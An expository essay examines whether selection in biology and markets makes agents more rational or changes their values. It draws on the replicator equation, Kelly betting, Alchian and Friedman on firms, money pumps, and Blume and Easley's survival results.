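# Does Selection Make Agents More Rational, and Can Agents Fix Their Values Against It?

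## What selection, rationality and values mean here

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some heritable types grow or persist more than others. Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace described it in living things in 1858, and later writers have applied the idea to firms, states, customs and beliefs. When the members of the population are agents, meaning people or organisations that choose, selection raises two separate questions. Does competition improve how agents decide? Does it change what they want? A population might come to decide very well while still wanting what its founders wanted, or its wants might change without any gain in skill.

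### How selection works

The usual statement of the conditions for natural selection, from the geneticist Richard Lewontin, is that members of the population differ from one another (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other members (inheritance), and the variants leave different numbers of offspring (differential growth). *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) examines several such statements and describes cases they handle badly. In one case, every individual splits into two copies of itself, but type A does so every day and type B every second day. Every individual leaves the same number of offspring, yet after ten days a single A has 1,024 descendants and a single B has 32. The outcome depends on growth per unit of time, which the number of offspring per individual doesn't always reflect.

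Godfrey-Smith also drops two requirements that people often attach to the idea. Parent and offspring need only be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations, so inheritance doesn't have to be exact copying. Variation doesn't have to be random either. A company that deliberately picks its next chief executive is shaping a successor, meaning any later agent that inherits influence. Selection can still act on the result, though it may then explain less of it.

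Persistence without reproduction is a harder case. Suppose disease kills more of type B than of type A and nobody reproduces. Godfrey-Smith largely agrees with those who deny that this culling alone amounts to evolution by natural selection. But firms and states can last for centuries without leaving offspring in any clear sense, so a definition of selection that covers them has to count survival as well as reproduction.

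The replicator equation puts the process into symbols. Let p be a type's share of the population, W the factor by which the type multiplies in one period, and M the average of those factors across the whole population. The share one period later is

p′ = p × W / M

In words, a type's share rises if the type grows faster than the average and falls if it grows more slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives a continuous version for small changes:

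dp/dt = p × (W − M) / M

The speed of change thus depends on the gap between the type and the average and on how common the type already is. A type with a share of zero stays at zero, because selection can only spread types that already exist. New types have to come from mutation, invention or immigration.

A small difference in growth rates can greatly change a population if it lasts. If two types start with equal shares and one grows at 2% a period while the other grows at 1%, the faster type holds 50.25% of the population after one period, 73% after 100 and more than 99% after 500. After 1,000 periods it outnumbers the other by about 19,000 to one, since (1.02/1.01)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 19,000. This is the simplest form of convergence, in which a mixed population becomes practically uniform. The change in shares depends only on the ratio of the two growth factors, so much the same would happen if both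 types were shrinking at slightly different rates.

A type's growth factor can change, because it often depends on which other types are present. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Defectors outgrow cooperators at every mix of the two, so their share climbs towards 100%, and everyone ends up with less than if all had cooperated. Selection favours types that grow faster than others, but this does not guarantee that the population as a whole gains.

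### Why average growth misleads

Real growth also varies from one period to the next, so it matters which average one uses. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) illustrates this with a gambling example that goes back to J. L. Kelly in 1956. Suppose that bets pay even odds and win with probability 0.6, and that a bettor stakes the same fraction q of her money on every race. Her average wealth after one race is 1 + 0.2q times her starting money, so staking everything gives the highest average. After twenty races, a bettor who stakes everything has an average of about 38 times her starting money, but she has only about a 1 in 27,000 chance of holding a million times her starting money and otherwise has nothing. A bettor who stakes a fifth each time has an average of only 2.2 times her starting money after twenty races, but in the long run her fortune grows at about 2% a race, faster than with any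 other fixed fraction.

The reason is that growth multiplies, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If a population starts at N₀ and multiplies by W₁, W₂ and so on, then

ln Nₜ = ln N₀ + ln W₁ + ln W₂ + … + ln Wₜ

Autzen and Okasha (2022) explain in *On geometric mean fitness* that if the periods are independent draws from the same distribution, the average of the logarithms approaches its expected value, E(ln W), by the law of large numbers. This is the long-run growth rate, and the type with the highest rate comes to dominate. When growth fluctuates, the logarithm of the average, ln E(W), is larger than E(ln W). The difference is roughly half the variance of W if average growth is close to one. A type with lower average growth can therefore take over if its growth is steadier.

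*Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* illustrates the size of the effect with a model of offspring and habitats taken from earlier work. A lineage in a rich but risky habitat multiplies by 1.2 in two generations out of three and by 0.7 in the third. In a poor but safe habitat it multiplies by 0.98 every generation, so it slowly dies out. Sending all offspring to the risky habitat yields average growth of 3.3% a generation, but a long-run rate of only about 0.27%. Sending a fifth of them to the safe habitat lowers the average to about 2.3% but raises the long-run rate to about 0.34%. Biologists call this behaviour bet-hedging: the lineage grows faster in the long run because some offspring go where the population is certain to shrink.

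A type's fitness is its long-run growth rate relative to its rivals. Autzen and Okasha point out that the logarithmic rule requires a large population with room to grow. In a small population, the probability that a rare type spreads to everyone can be the better predictor. Even in a large one, the eventual winner may first spend a long time close to extinction. Crowding can also change which measure is right. They conclude that no measure of fitness is correct for every model, and that a measure should be chosen because it identifies the type that rivals cannot invade.

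### Three senses of rationality

The ambiguity of "more rational" has caused a good deal of confusion. The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik separated three meanings in 2006, and Bhui, Dorst and colleagues adopt his distinction in *The roots of rationality*, their review of how agents come to behave adaptively. Psychologists and philosophers usually mean that the agent reached its decision through sound reasoning. Economists mean that the agent's choices are consistent with one stable ranking, however the choices came about. An agent who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is irrational in this sense. Biologists mean behaviour that maximises fitness.

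Kelly's race shows that sound reasoning, consistent choices and success under selection don't always go together. One bettor cares only about her expected winnings, does the arithmetic correctly and stakes everything every time. Her reasoning is sound and her choices are consistent, but she is almost sure to go broke. Another stakes a fifth of his money each time because his grandmother told him five is lucky. His reasoning is worthless, but his choices are consistent, since they match those of someone who maximises the logarithm of wealth, and his money grows as fast as any fixed fraction allows. If children copy their parents' staking rule and family size follows wealth, bettors like him will crowd out bettors like her.

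The same case shows how fitness differs from utility. Utility is a number that represents what an agent prefers, while fitness is the growth rate of a type in an environment. The ruined bettor maximized her utility by choosing the gamble she ranked highest, but her preferences do badly when the returns from repeated bets multiply.

Consistency is therefore not enough for fitness. Berg and Gigerenzer (2006), in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?*, credit Kacelnik and two colleagues with showing that economists' consistency axioms are neither necessary nor sufficient for biologically adaptive behaviour. Accurate beliefs are not always necessary either. Bhui and colleagues mention self-deception, which can benefit an agent if it makes the agent better at deceiving others.

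Selection makes agents more rational in the biologists' sense almost by definition, though the rules it shapes are suited to past conditions. *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?* (2011) warns that several rules may do equally well where they evolved, yet some of them may fail badly somewhere new, such as a laboratory. *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence* points out that attention, memory and planning use biological resources, which limits the intelligence that selection can produce. Whether competition also leads to sound reasoning and consistent choice remains open.

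### Decision procedures and values

An agent's decision procedure is the way it gets from its beliefs and values to an action. Its values are what it ultimately aims at. Two investors can make the same forecasts and use the same rules for how much to bet, even if one wants to build a cathedral and the other wants to leave a fortune to her nieces.

In animals, the distinction between values and rationality has some basis in biology. Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, argues that an important role of some genes is to define goals, in the form of rewards and punishers. He considers this efficient because the animal can then choose its actions during its lifetime. If he is right, biological selection has worked on something close to values and left much of the detail of behaviour to learning. Rolls adds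 that humans can also act through multistep planning and reasoning, and that this route serves different interests from the one based on gene-defined rewards.

Selection acts on whole agents, each a package of a procedure and a set of values. A good staking rule can therefore keep a taste for cathedrals going for generations, until a rival appears with the same rule and values that take fewer resources to satisfy. Robin Hanson's *On Evolved Values* argues that an agent whose actions spread the colour purple is not necessarily succeeding in evolutionary terms. If purple does nothing for the rest of the package that promotes it, and that package reproduces more slowly than its rivals, purple will spread for a while and then decline along with the package. Values can also change without selection through value drift, which is unintended change over time or from an agent to its successors.

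### Markets, war and imitation

Genes are only one carrier of types, and selection on them is slow. Bhui and colleagues give 2,000 to 20,000 years for selection on the gene that lets adults digest milk, whereas the first modern stock exchange is just over 420 years old. In a market, the types are ways of doing business, and the quantity that grows is capital, as money moves to those who earn higher returns. War moves land, people and tax revenue from losers to winners, and the winners' institutions often spread as a result.

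Selection can work through imitation, without anyone dying or going bankrupt. Suppose each person compares their latest payoff with that of someone picked at random and, if the other person did better, switches to that person's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Karl Schlag proved in 1998 that this rule yields the replicator equation, which can also describe selection through breeding.

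Selection does not always eliminate inferior strategies, and whether it does depends on how agents learn. The replicator equation eventually eliminates any strategy that does worse than some alternative in every circumstance, as long as all strategies are present at the start. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a learning rule under which such a strategy can survive in endless cycles, even though people look at every available strategy and switch only to ones that currently do better than their own.

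These channels differ most in what they pass on. Conquest may impose a whole legal order, including its aims, on a province. An imitator can copy a rival's method and keep her own purposes, so imitation may make decision procedures alike without bringing values closer together.

### The main positions

Some argue that competition favours rational decision-makers, because agents who choose well survive, gather resources and gain influence until they dominate. Sceptics reply that markets can keep poor decision-makers in business, that some environments favour choices that break economists' rules of rationality, and that selection among long-lived agents may be too weak to matter.

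Hanson argues that competition keeps shaping values, so people content to pursue the values they now have must accept that tendencies like theirs will make up "a declining fraction of future behavior". Others answer that far-sighted agents can keep their values, since agents with almost any aim have a reason to survive and gather resources first. *Should we expect the future to be good* disputes a related argument by Paul Christiano, which starts from the premise that a generation that uses its own values to guide how it creates the next one will influence it disproportionately. Another proposal is to end the competition, either by agreement or through what Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. This risks value lock-in, in which one set of values keeps control for a very long time.

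Some people also hope that argument, rather than competition, could shape values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* defends a related idea, that people might reach a very good future by aiming at it, however narrow the target. For example, very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but engineers found them by looking for them. Natural selection also produced wings, more than once, without anyone aiming for them.

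## The case that competition rewards better decisions

The view that competition makes agents more rational rests on a short argument:

1. An agent's decisions affect how long it survives and what resources it gathers.
2. Agents with better decision procedures survive longer and gather more, on average.
3. Later agents inherit these procedures or copy them.
4. So better procedures spread.

Most of the disagreement concerns the second premise, which is trivial if "better" only means "leads to faster growth". The argument becomes interesting when "better" means something we can recognise without counting survivors, such as forming true beliefs or choosing consistently. Its main versions differ over which quality makes decisions better and why that quality should lead to faster growth.

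### True beliefs

In *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) applied the argument to induction, which means expecting the future to resemble the past. He pointed out that every reasonable expectation depends on treating one situation as similar to another. Someone who falls ill after eating a red berry could group the next berry with it by colour, by shape or by the day of the week on which she found it, but only some of these groupings help her predict anything. Quine thought that people are born with a sense of similarity, and that natural selection presumably explains why it works as well as it does. Creatures that keep getting their inductions wrong have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". He was talking about primitive inductions, though. He thought that the sense of similarity changes as a person matures and that scientific theory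 eventually moves a long way from the animal version, so selection might explain why people are good at judging berries without explaining why some of them are good at physics.

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, reconstructs a broader argument from hints in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett calls something an intentional system if it believes what it ought to believe given its senses and history, wants what it ought to want given its biological needs, and acts accordingly. He thought people could treat even strange creatures on another planet as intentional systems, provided natural selection had operated there. In Stich's reconstruction, true beliefs usually help an organism cope with its surroundings, so organisms with a higher ratio of true to false beliefs outcompete others of their species. Selection therefore favours ways of inferring that generally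 yield true beliefs, and an organism that infers in those ways is rational.

If that is right, psychologists who report widespread errors in reasoning must be misreading their results. In one of the experiments Stich describes, Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half masked, and asked which hidden halves they needed to see to check a rule: if there is a circle on the left, there is a circle on the right. The answer is the card with a circle on its left and the card without one on its right. Only five of 128 university students answered correctly. But when the rule was that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose correctly. The second result gives the optimist some support, since people seem to reason better about realistic cases. But checking postage played no part in human evolution, so learning must account for part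 of the success.

Stich cites an experiment on rats against the first step of the argument. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats distinctively flavoured food or water, then enough radiation to make them sick. After a single episode the rats strongly avoided that flavour, and other laboratories found the same effect when the radiation came up to twelve hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage or food pellets of a particular size. They behaved as if they believed that the flavour caused the illness. Such a belief was false in the laboratory, and Stich suspects it would usually be false in the wild too, where many illnesses have nothing to do with food.

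Such a habit can still help an animal survive. Suppose that when a rat falls ill after eating a new food, the food is the cause one time in ten. A rat that avoids the food afterwards is wrong nine times out of ten, but each of those errors only removes a safe food from its diet, while eating a harmful food again might kill it.

One reply is that the rat need not believe anything false. Someone who thinks a gun is probably unloaded still does not point it at anyone, and her caution does not mean she believes it is loaded. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The evolution of misbelief*, apply this distinction in looking for false beliefs that selection favoured because holding them was itself useful, so they exclude cautious habits that involve no false belief. Of the candidates they examined, only positive illusions qualified, such as an overly favourable view of one's own abilities. Dennett thus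 came to accept a narrow exception. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, take up the common-sense view that true beliefs are better guides to the world than false ones, which Alvin Plantinga had challenged by arguing that evolution rewards only fitness.

The argument from true beliefs is strongest where mistakes seriously harm the agent and the same kind of situation recurs. It gives much less reason to expect accuracy about distant or abstract matters, where a false belief may do the agent no harm.

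### Firms without foresight

A firm can make money without understanding why, and the economist Armen Alchian built a theory on this possibility. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) begins with a problem for the usual assumption that firms maximise profit. One plan may offer a higher average profit than another but a wider spread of possible results. Alchian writes that it is nonsensical to ask which of them is the maximum. A manager can prefer one spread of outcomes to the other, but the goal of maximising profit doesn't determine which she should choose. The market still sorts firms afterwards by whether they made money.

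Alchian illustrates this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still moving. An observer might call them wise or efficient, though they were merely lucky. If the petrol supplies move to another road, some of the stranded travellers can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though nobody has changed course.

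Real managers have some foresight, which Alchian adds to his account as imitation and trial and error. Firms copy the markups, accounting ratios and advertising policies of successful rivals, often without knowing which of these made the difference. Imitation works like heredity in biology, and copying errors supply some of the new variants. An industry can therefore respond to events that its members ignore. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says in a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs and survive more often, so the industry ends up using less labour.

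In Alchian's account, surviving firms need positive profits, and for that they only have to be better than their actual competitors, just as somebody wins a race even if all the runners loaf. A century of survival is also weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started out and what risks they took. Alchian illustrates how long luck alone can last with an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, each pair stopping when the winner of the first toss and the other player are level again. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. If they left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years.

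Milton Friedman went further in 1953, claiming that in a wide range of circumstances firms behave as if they were rationally maximising their expected returns and had all the information they needed to do so. He compared them to an expert billiard player, whose shots one can predict by supposing that he solves the equations of motion, although he doesn't. Selection was one of Friedman's reasons for believing this. He argued that even if habit or chance drives a firm's decisions, the firm prospers and expands when they match what a maximiser would do, and tends to lose resources when they don't. He put more weight on the hypothesis's success in countless applications, though he admitted that this evidence was hard to document.

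Friedman's claim is much stronger than Alchian's, as a town with three bakeries illustrates. Suppose the best possible method would produce a loaf for $1.00, but nobody in town has thought of it, and the bakeries' actual costs are $1.40, $1.50 and $1.70. If competition pushes the price down to $1.55, the third bakery closes and the other two survive, as Alchian would predict, though neither is close to using the best method. For Friedman's conclusion to hold, someone has to find a method close to the best one, and it has to spread before conditions change. Sidney Winter later objected to Alchian's account of how methods spread, arguing that other firms may be unable to learn what made a firm successful if that firm did not consciously choose it. He also noted that weak competition puts only limited pressure on firms, and how strong the pressure is in practice is an empirical question.

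Readers often confuse the two claims. Econlib's short biography, *Armen A. Alchian*, credits him with the view that the managers of surviving firms came close to maximising profits. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as saying that firms cannot operate as rational maximisers, though economists may still model them that way. According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), both evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation admire Alchian's article. The article fits the weaker reading better. Alchian writes that success comes from the actions that firms actually try, and that an economist who expects them to converge on the best possible action may be "pushing his luck too far".

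### Exploiting inconsistent choices

Alchian's runners can all loaf because none of them gains by punishing the others' laziness. This changes when a rival can profit directly from someone's mistakes. The standard example is the money pump, which exploits an agent whose preferences are circular. Suppose Ana prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and each preference is worth more than a dollar to her. She starts with a ticket to Chicago.

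1. A dealer offers her a New York ticket for her Chicago ticket and $1. She accepts.
2. He offers her a Memphis ticket for the New York ticket and $1. She accepts.
3. He offers her the Chicago ticket for the Memphis ticket and $1. She accepts again.

Ana has the ticket she started with and $3 less. She welcomed every trade, and nothing in her preferences would stop her from making the same trades again.

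The example of the three cities comes from *AGI-08 Talk* by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009), who observes that a person with such preferences could waste her time and energy driving in circles even without a dealer. Inconsistent beliefs can expose an agent to similar losses. If Ana assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain, she will pay up to 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and the same for one worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets for 60 cents each collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather.

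Omohundro generalises from such cases using the expected utility theorem. In his version, an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility, which is the average of its utility over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely it thinks they are. It must also update those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Otherwise others can exploit it, making it lose resources and get nothing it values in return. This argument combines the theorem, which shows that preferences satisfying certain axioms have this mathematical form, with a separate claim that an agent loses something by violating an axiom. Whether it does depends on the trades it meets.

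Competitors have a reason to look for such weaknesses, so Omohundro concludes that both markets and biological evolution push agents towards rationality. But this pressure acts only on weaknesses that competitors are currently exploiting. He argues that a self-improving AI could examine its own design and consider every possible weakness, including those no rival has yet discovered. It would have an incentive to remove them all, as long as doing so did not take too many resources. Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008), the paper behind the talk, predicts that self-improving systems will express their goals as utility functions and try to approximate rational economic behaviour.

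That prediction does not depend on selection, since a single far-sighted system could repair itself without any rivals. A utility function would also be an efficient way to repair circular preferences. With 1,000 options, more than 166 million sets of three could contain a circle, but an agent that gives each option a score and always prefers the higher one cannot have any circles. Finding scores that match what the agent cares about is the hard part. If the scores don't match, the agent becomes consistent by giving up some of its old aims.

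Real rivals may not offer trades like the dealer's. To profit, he has to discover Ana's circular preferences, have the right tickets available and earn more than the search costs him, all before she notices the pattern. Casinos' steady profits aren't clear evidence of such trades, because a gambler who enjoys the evening may have consistent preferences. The pure money pump is a thought experiment, and the losses from real inconsistencies may be small or rare. If Ana's circular preferences cost her 0.1 per cent of her wealth each year, and fixing them would take time and attention worth 0.5 per cent of her wealth a year, the wealth of agents like her will grow faster than that of agents who keep their preferences consistent.

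Pumping may also remove the victims it depends on. As agents like Ana become rarer, dealers spend longer looking for each one, until the search is no longer profitable. A few inconsistent agents could then survive indefinitely. Ana could also easily protect herself by refusing ever to pay for a ticket she has already given up. She would then turn down the third trade but keep her circular preferences. Exploitation therefore favours agents who are hard to exploit, and an agent can be hard to exploit without being consistent.

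### Attitudes to risk

Consistent agents can also lose to one another, because consistency leaves open how much risk to take. In Kelly's race, which pays even money and which the bettor wins 60% of the time, someone who stakes a fraction f of her wealth multiplies it by 1 + f when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. Her long-run growth rate, in logarithms, is

g(f) = 0.6 × ln(1 + f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − f)

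Staking 20% gives 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about +0.020 a bet. Staking 50% gives 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.693, or about −0.034. Growth is fastest when a slight increase in the stake, f, would add as much through wins as it takes away through losses. This happens when 0.6/(1 + f) = 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. Above a stake of about 39%, wealth shrinks in the long run even though every bet is in the bettor's favour.

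The table shows what $1 becomes after 100 bets, first as an average over all possible results and then if the bettor wins exactly 60 times.

| Stake | Growth rate per bet | Average wealth | Wealth after 60 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.015 | $7.24 | $4.50 |
| 20% | +0.020 | $50.50 | $7.49 |
| 40% | −0.002 | $2,200 | $0.78 |
| 50% | −0.034 | $13,781 | $0.03 |

The enormous averages in the lower rows come from rare runs of luck. A bettor who stakes half her wealth needs at least 68 wins in 100 to finish ahead of one who stakes a fifth on the same races, and the chance of that is about 6%. Her chances are much better over a few bets, but over thousands she is almost certain to fall behind. The result over a few bets fits Alchian's remark that the more uncertain the world is, the more likely profits are to go to the venturesome and lucky.

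In the second premise of the original argument, "on average" therefore has to refer to long-run growth. That settles the choice between Alchian's two plans, at least when a firm repeatedly faces the same gamble and reinvests everything it has.

Consistency alone doesn't determine how much a bettor should stake. One bettor might stake everything because she values every extra dollar equally, while another stakes a fifth of her wealth because she values each doubling of it equally. Both are consistent, so no dealer can lead either of them through a series of trades that guarantees her a loss. Selection in this race favours the second bettor, so it favours a particular attitude to risk as well as consistent choice. If the first bettor does care about each dollar equally, perhaps because each one feeds another child, competition selects against what she values as well as how she decides.

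The attitude to risk that selection favours depends on whether a risk hits everyone at once or each individual separately. Suppose a thousand cousins each bet on a separate race and share the winnings equally after every round. Staking everything each time would eventually ruin a lone bettor, but about 600 of the cousins win each round, so if they all stake everything, the family's wealth grows by about 20% a round, far faster than if they each stake a fifth.

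## What market models show about who survives

Alchian and Friedman wrote about firms, but a similar argument applies to anyone who trades. According to the market selection hypothesis, trade moves wealth towards people with accurate beliefs until they own almost everything and prices reflect their views. The economist Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who consistently forecast share prices better than average would accumulate wealth, giving their forecasts more and more weight. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) surveys attempts to prove the hypothesis. The hypothesis holds under conditions that economists can now state exactly, but real markets fail to meet several of them.

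### How wealth moves to the better forecaster

Suppose a fair coin is tossed once each period, and two traders start with $100 each. Trader A thinks heads has a 50% chance, and trader B thinks it has a 55% chance. Each bets all their money every period, splitting it between heads and tails in proportion to their beliefs. The bets on the winning side share the pot in proportion to their size. In the first period, A puts $50 on each side, and B puts $55 on heads and $45 on tails.

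If the first toss is heads, A ends up with $95.24 and B with $104.76. If the second is then tails, A has $100.50 and B has $99.50. Each pair of one head and one tail raises A's wealth relative to B's by about 1%, since (50/55) × (50/45) ≈ 1.01. After 1,000 tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, A is about 150 times as rich as B.

Prices change along with wealth. At the start, $105 of the $200 in the pot is on heads, so a ticket that pays $1 on heads costs 52.5 cents. That is the average of the two beliefs, weighted by wealth, and it moves towards 50 cents as A grows richer. Blume and Easley point out that the traders' shares of wealth change exactly as probabilities do under Bayes' rule. Someone who began by giving A's and B's theories equal chances, and updated after each toss, would always give heads a probability equal to the ticket's price in dollars. The price therefore reflects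 the evidence from past tosses, even though neither trader changes their beliefs.

If no trader is exactly right, the one closest to the truth ends up with nearly all the money, and the price can become less accurate than it was at the start. Suppose traders bet repeatedly on a fair coin, using a contract that pays $1 for heads. Two equally rich traders put the chance of heads at 45% and 55%. Their errors cancel, so the price starts at 50 cents. If a third trader who believes 54% joins them, she ends up with nearly everything because she is more accurate than either of the others, and the price settles at 54 cents. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about the standard models of market selection. By favouring the most accurate trader, the market loses the accuracy that came from balancing opposite biases.

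### The survival index

In the example, both traders put all their money back into the next bet, but real people also decide how much to spend. According to *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000), Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves at the same rate, traders who maximise the expected logarithm of wealth eventually own everything. If nobody maximises it, the most accurate forecasters won't necessarily end up with the most wealth.

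Sandroni let traders choose how much to save in an economy whose assets resemble fruit trees with uncertain harvests. He found that if all traders are equally patient and some have correct expectations, only those with correct expectations survive. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended the result to complete markets more generally. A market is complete if people can bet for or against every event that affects how much they will be able to consume. A tenant who expects house prices in her town to fall may have no way to bet on it, in which case the market is incomplete.

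Their result needs several other assumptions:

- There are finitely many traders, who live forever and take prices as given.
- Every trader maximises expected utility and gives some probability to everything that can happen.
- Extra consumption becomes enormously valuable to a trader as her consumption approaches zero.
- The total amount available to consume stays between fixed limits.

A trader vanishes if her consumption approaches zero over time, and otherwise she survives. This is a weak standard, because a trader whose consumption keeps returning to a decent level survives even if these good spells become ever rarer.

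Every trader in this economy chooses consistently, which makes them all rational in the economists' sense. Blume and Easley also prove that any rule for forecasting from past events, however foolish, is compatible with consistent choice. The theorems therefore compare consistent traders with different beliefs and patience, and can't show that consistent traders would beat inconsistent ones.

Patience enters through the discount factor, β. A trader with a discount factor of 0.95 values consumption next period at 95% of the same consumption now. If the events are independent draws from fixed probabilities, like coin tosses, a trader's survival index is

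s = ln β − I

Here I is the relative entropy of her beliefs from the truth, which measures how wrong they are. If event k has true probability pₖ and she gives it probability qₖ, then

I = Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / qₖ)

This is zero if her beliefs are correct and positive otherwise. Any trader whose index is lower than someone else's vanishes, with probability one.

Each trader plans her consumption for every possible sequence of events. She chooses an amount at which the price of consumption matches her extra utility from consuming a little more, multiplied by her discount for the delay and the probability she gave to that sequence. If trader A has a lower index than trader B, A's extra utility grows without limit relative to B's. B's extra utility can't fall to zero, because total consumption is limited. A's must therefore grow without limit, which happens only if A's consumption shrinks towards nothing.

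The index doesn't include attitudes to risk, although they determined who won Kelly's race. This is partly because the assumptions exclude a bettor who stakes everything on one outcome. Under these assumptions, a trader's need for more consumption becomes extreme as her consumption nears zero, so she always keeps some wealth for every event she considers possible.

### Patience can outweigh accuracy

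Suppose that B, who is wrong about the coin, is slightly more patient than A.

| Trader | Belief in heads | Discount factor | ln β | Relative entropy | Survival index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.95 | −0.0513 | 0 | −0.0513 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.96 | −0.0408 | 0.0050 | −0.0458 |

B has the higher index, so B survives and A vanishes, although A's belief is exactly right. B loses money to A on bad bets but more than makes up for it by saving more. In the long run, the price of a bet on heads reflects B's belief of 55%. B could put the chance of heads as high as 57% and still outlast A.

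This takes a long time. If both value consumption logarithmically and start with equal amounts, B consumes only about 1.7 times as much as A after 100 evenly split tosses, and about 230 times as much after 1,000. Over the first 100 tosses, luck matters more than the difference in the index, and A is still ahead at the end of them about 30% of the time.

The discount factor describes how much a trader cares about later consumption, so it is part of her values. The market therefore selects on values as well as beliefs. Because A preferred to consume early and did so, A's disappearance isn't evidence that A made a mistake.

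Firms face a similar choice between paying out money and keeping it. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 paper by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who take profit maximisation to mean maximising the expected discounted sum of dividends. Firms that do this almost surely fail in finite time, because money paid out to owners can't cover later losses. Firms following some other rules have a chance of lasting forever. If new firms are varied enough, practically all survivors will eventually be firms that did not maximise profits, which is close to the opposite of what Friedman expected.

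The limit on total consumption matters too, since real economies grow. For traders whose utility is a power of consumption, c^δ/δ, Blume and Easley derive a new index that adds δ times the economy's growth rate to the old one. Suppose A and B are now equally patient and the economy grows by 2% a period. B still has logarithmic utility (δ = 0), but A has δ = −1, so extra consumption loses its value faster for A as A grows richer. Growth lowers A's index by about 0.020, while B's false belief lowers B's by only 0.005, so B takes over again. A expects to be richer later, so it has less reason to save. Blume and Easley note that the same thing would happen in an economy without risk, so the effect comes from how traders spread consumption over time.

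### Traders who learn

So far A and B have held fixed beliefs. In complete markets, all else being equal, Blume and Easley found that selection favours traders who start by giving the truth some probability and then update by Bayes' rule. Among these, it favours those with fewer unknowns to estimate. They all learn the truth eventually, but those with more to estimate lose enough along the way to vanish.

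Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, compare such traders with users of no-regret algorithms, which need no theory of how the world works. Regret here is the gap between the logarithm of a trader's wealth and what she would have had with the best fixed way of splitting her money, chosen in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm keeps the average gap per period shrinking towards zero whatever happens. Regret determines relative wealth exactly:

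ln(wealth of A / wealth of B) = regret of B − regret of A + a constant

A trader therefore survives only if her regret stays within a fixed distance of every rival's, so low regret isn't enough. A Bayesian who considers a finite list of theories, one of them true, has expected regret that never exceeds a constant. The regret of a good no-regret algorithm grows like the logarithm of time. That growth is very slow, but a trader who uses the algorithm still vanishes when competing with the Bayesian.

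The Bayesian can lose her advantage if none of the theories she considers is exactly right. Carla considers only two theories of the coin, that heads has a 51% chance or a 60% chance. She soon settles on 51%, close to the true 50%. Dev starts out treating every possible chance of heads as equally likely, so he learns more slowly but doesn't exclude the truth. Carla's error costs her about 0.0002 in the logarithm of her wealth on every toss. Dev's losses per toss keep shrinking, and on average he overtakes her after roughly 17,000 tosses. If Carla's list had contained 50% instead of 51%, Dev would typically have less than 1% of her wealth after a million tosses.

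Small random mistakes in applying Bayes' rule also ruin a trader, even if the mistakes average out to zero. Easley and colleagues propose repairs, such as never letting the weight on any theory fall too close to zero, so that the trader can recover if the world changes. In their model, the ideal reasoner beats everyone if the theories she considers include the true one, but otherwise she loses to traders using a method they describe as a kind of bounded rationality.

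### When some bets are missing

In an incomplete market, an accurate trader may have no way to take money from a mistaken one. Blume and Easley construct an example with a single asset, which doubles the buyer's money each period. One buyer knows this, while the other wrongly expects it to triple his money. Given their preferences, the accurate buyer saves a quarter of his wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths. Both earn the same return, so the ratio of the optimist's wealth to the accurate buyer's grows by half each period. The accurate buyer's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 40% after one period, 12% after five and less than 2% after ten.

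If the two could bet directly on the asset's return, the accurate buyer could sell the optimist tickets that pay out only when the asset triples a buyer's money. The accurate buyer would keep the price of the tickets and never have to pay out. The optimist survives only because nobody can offer him this bet. Blume and Easley say that in a more complicated version of the example, adding the missing bets makes the optimist vanish.

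Their example is contrived, as they admit, but later work suggests that the problem is general. *Belief heterogeneity and survival in incomplete markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2012) shows that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never converge to the truth. This happens whatever the traders' discount factors, so even impatient traders with wrong beliefs can survive.

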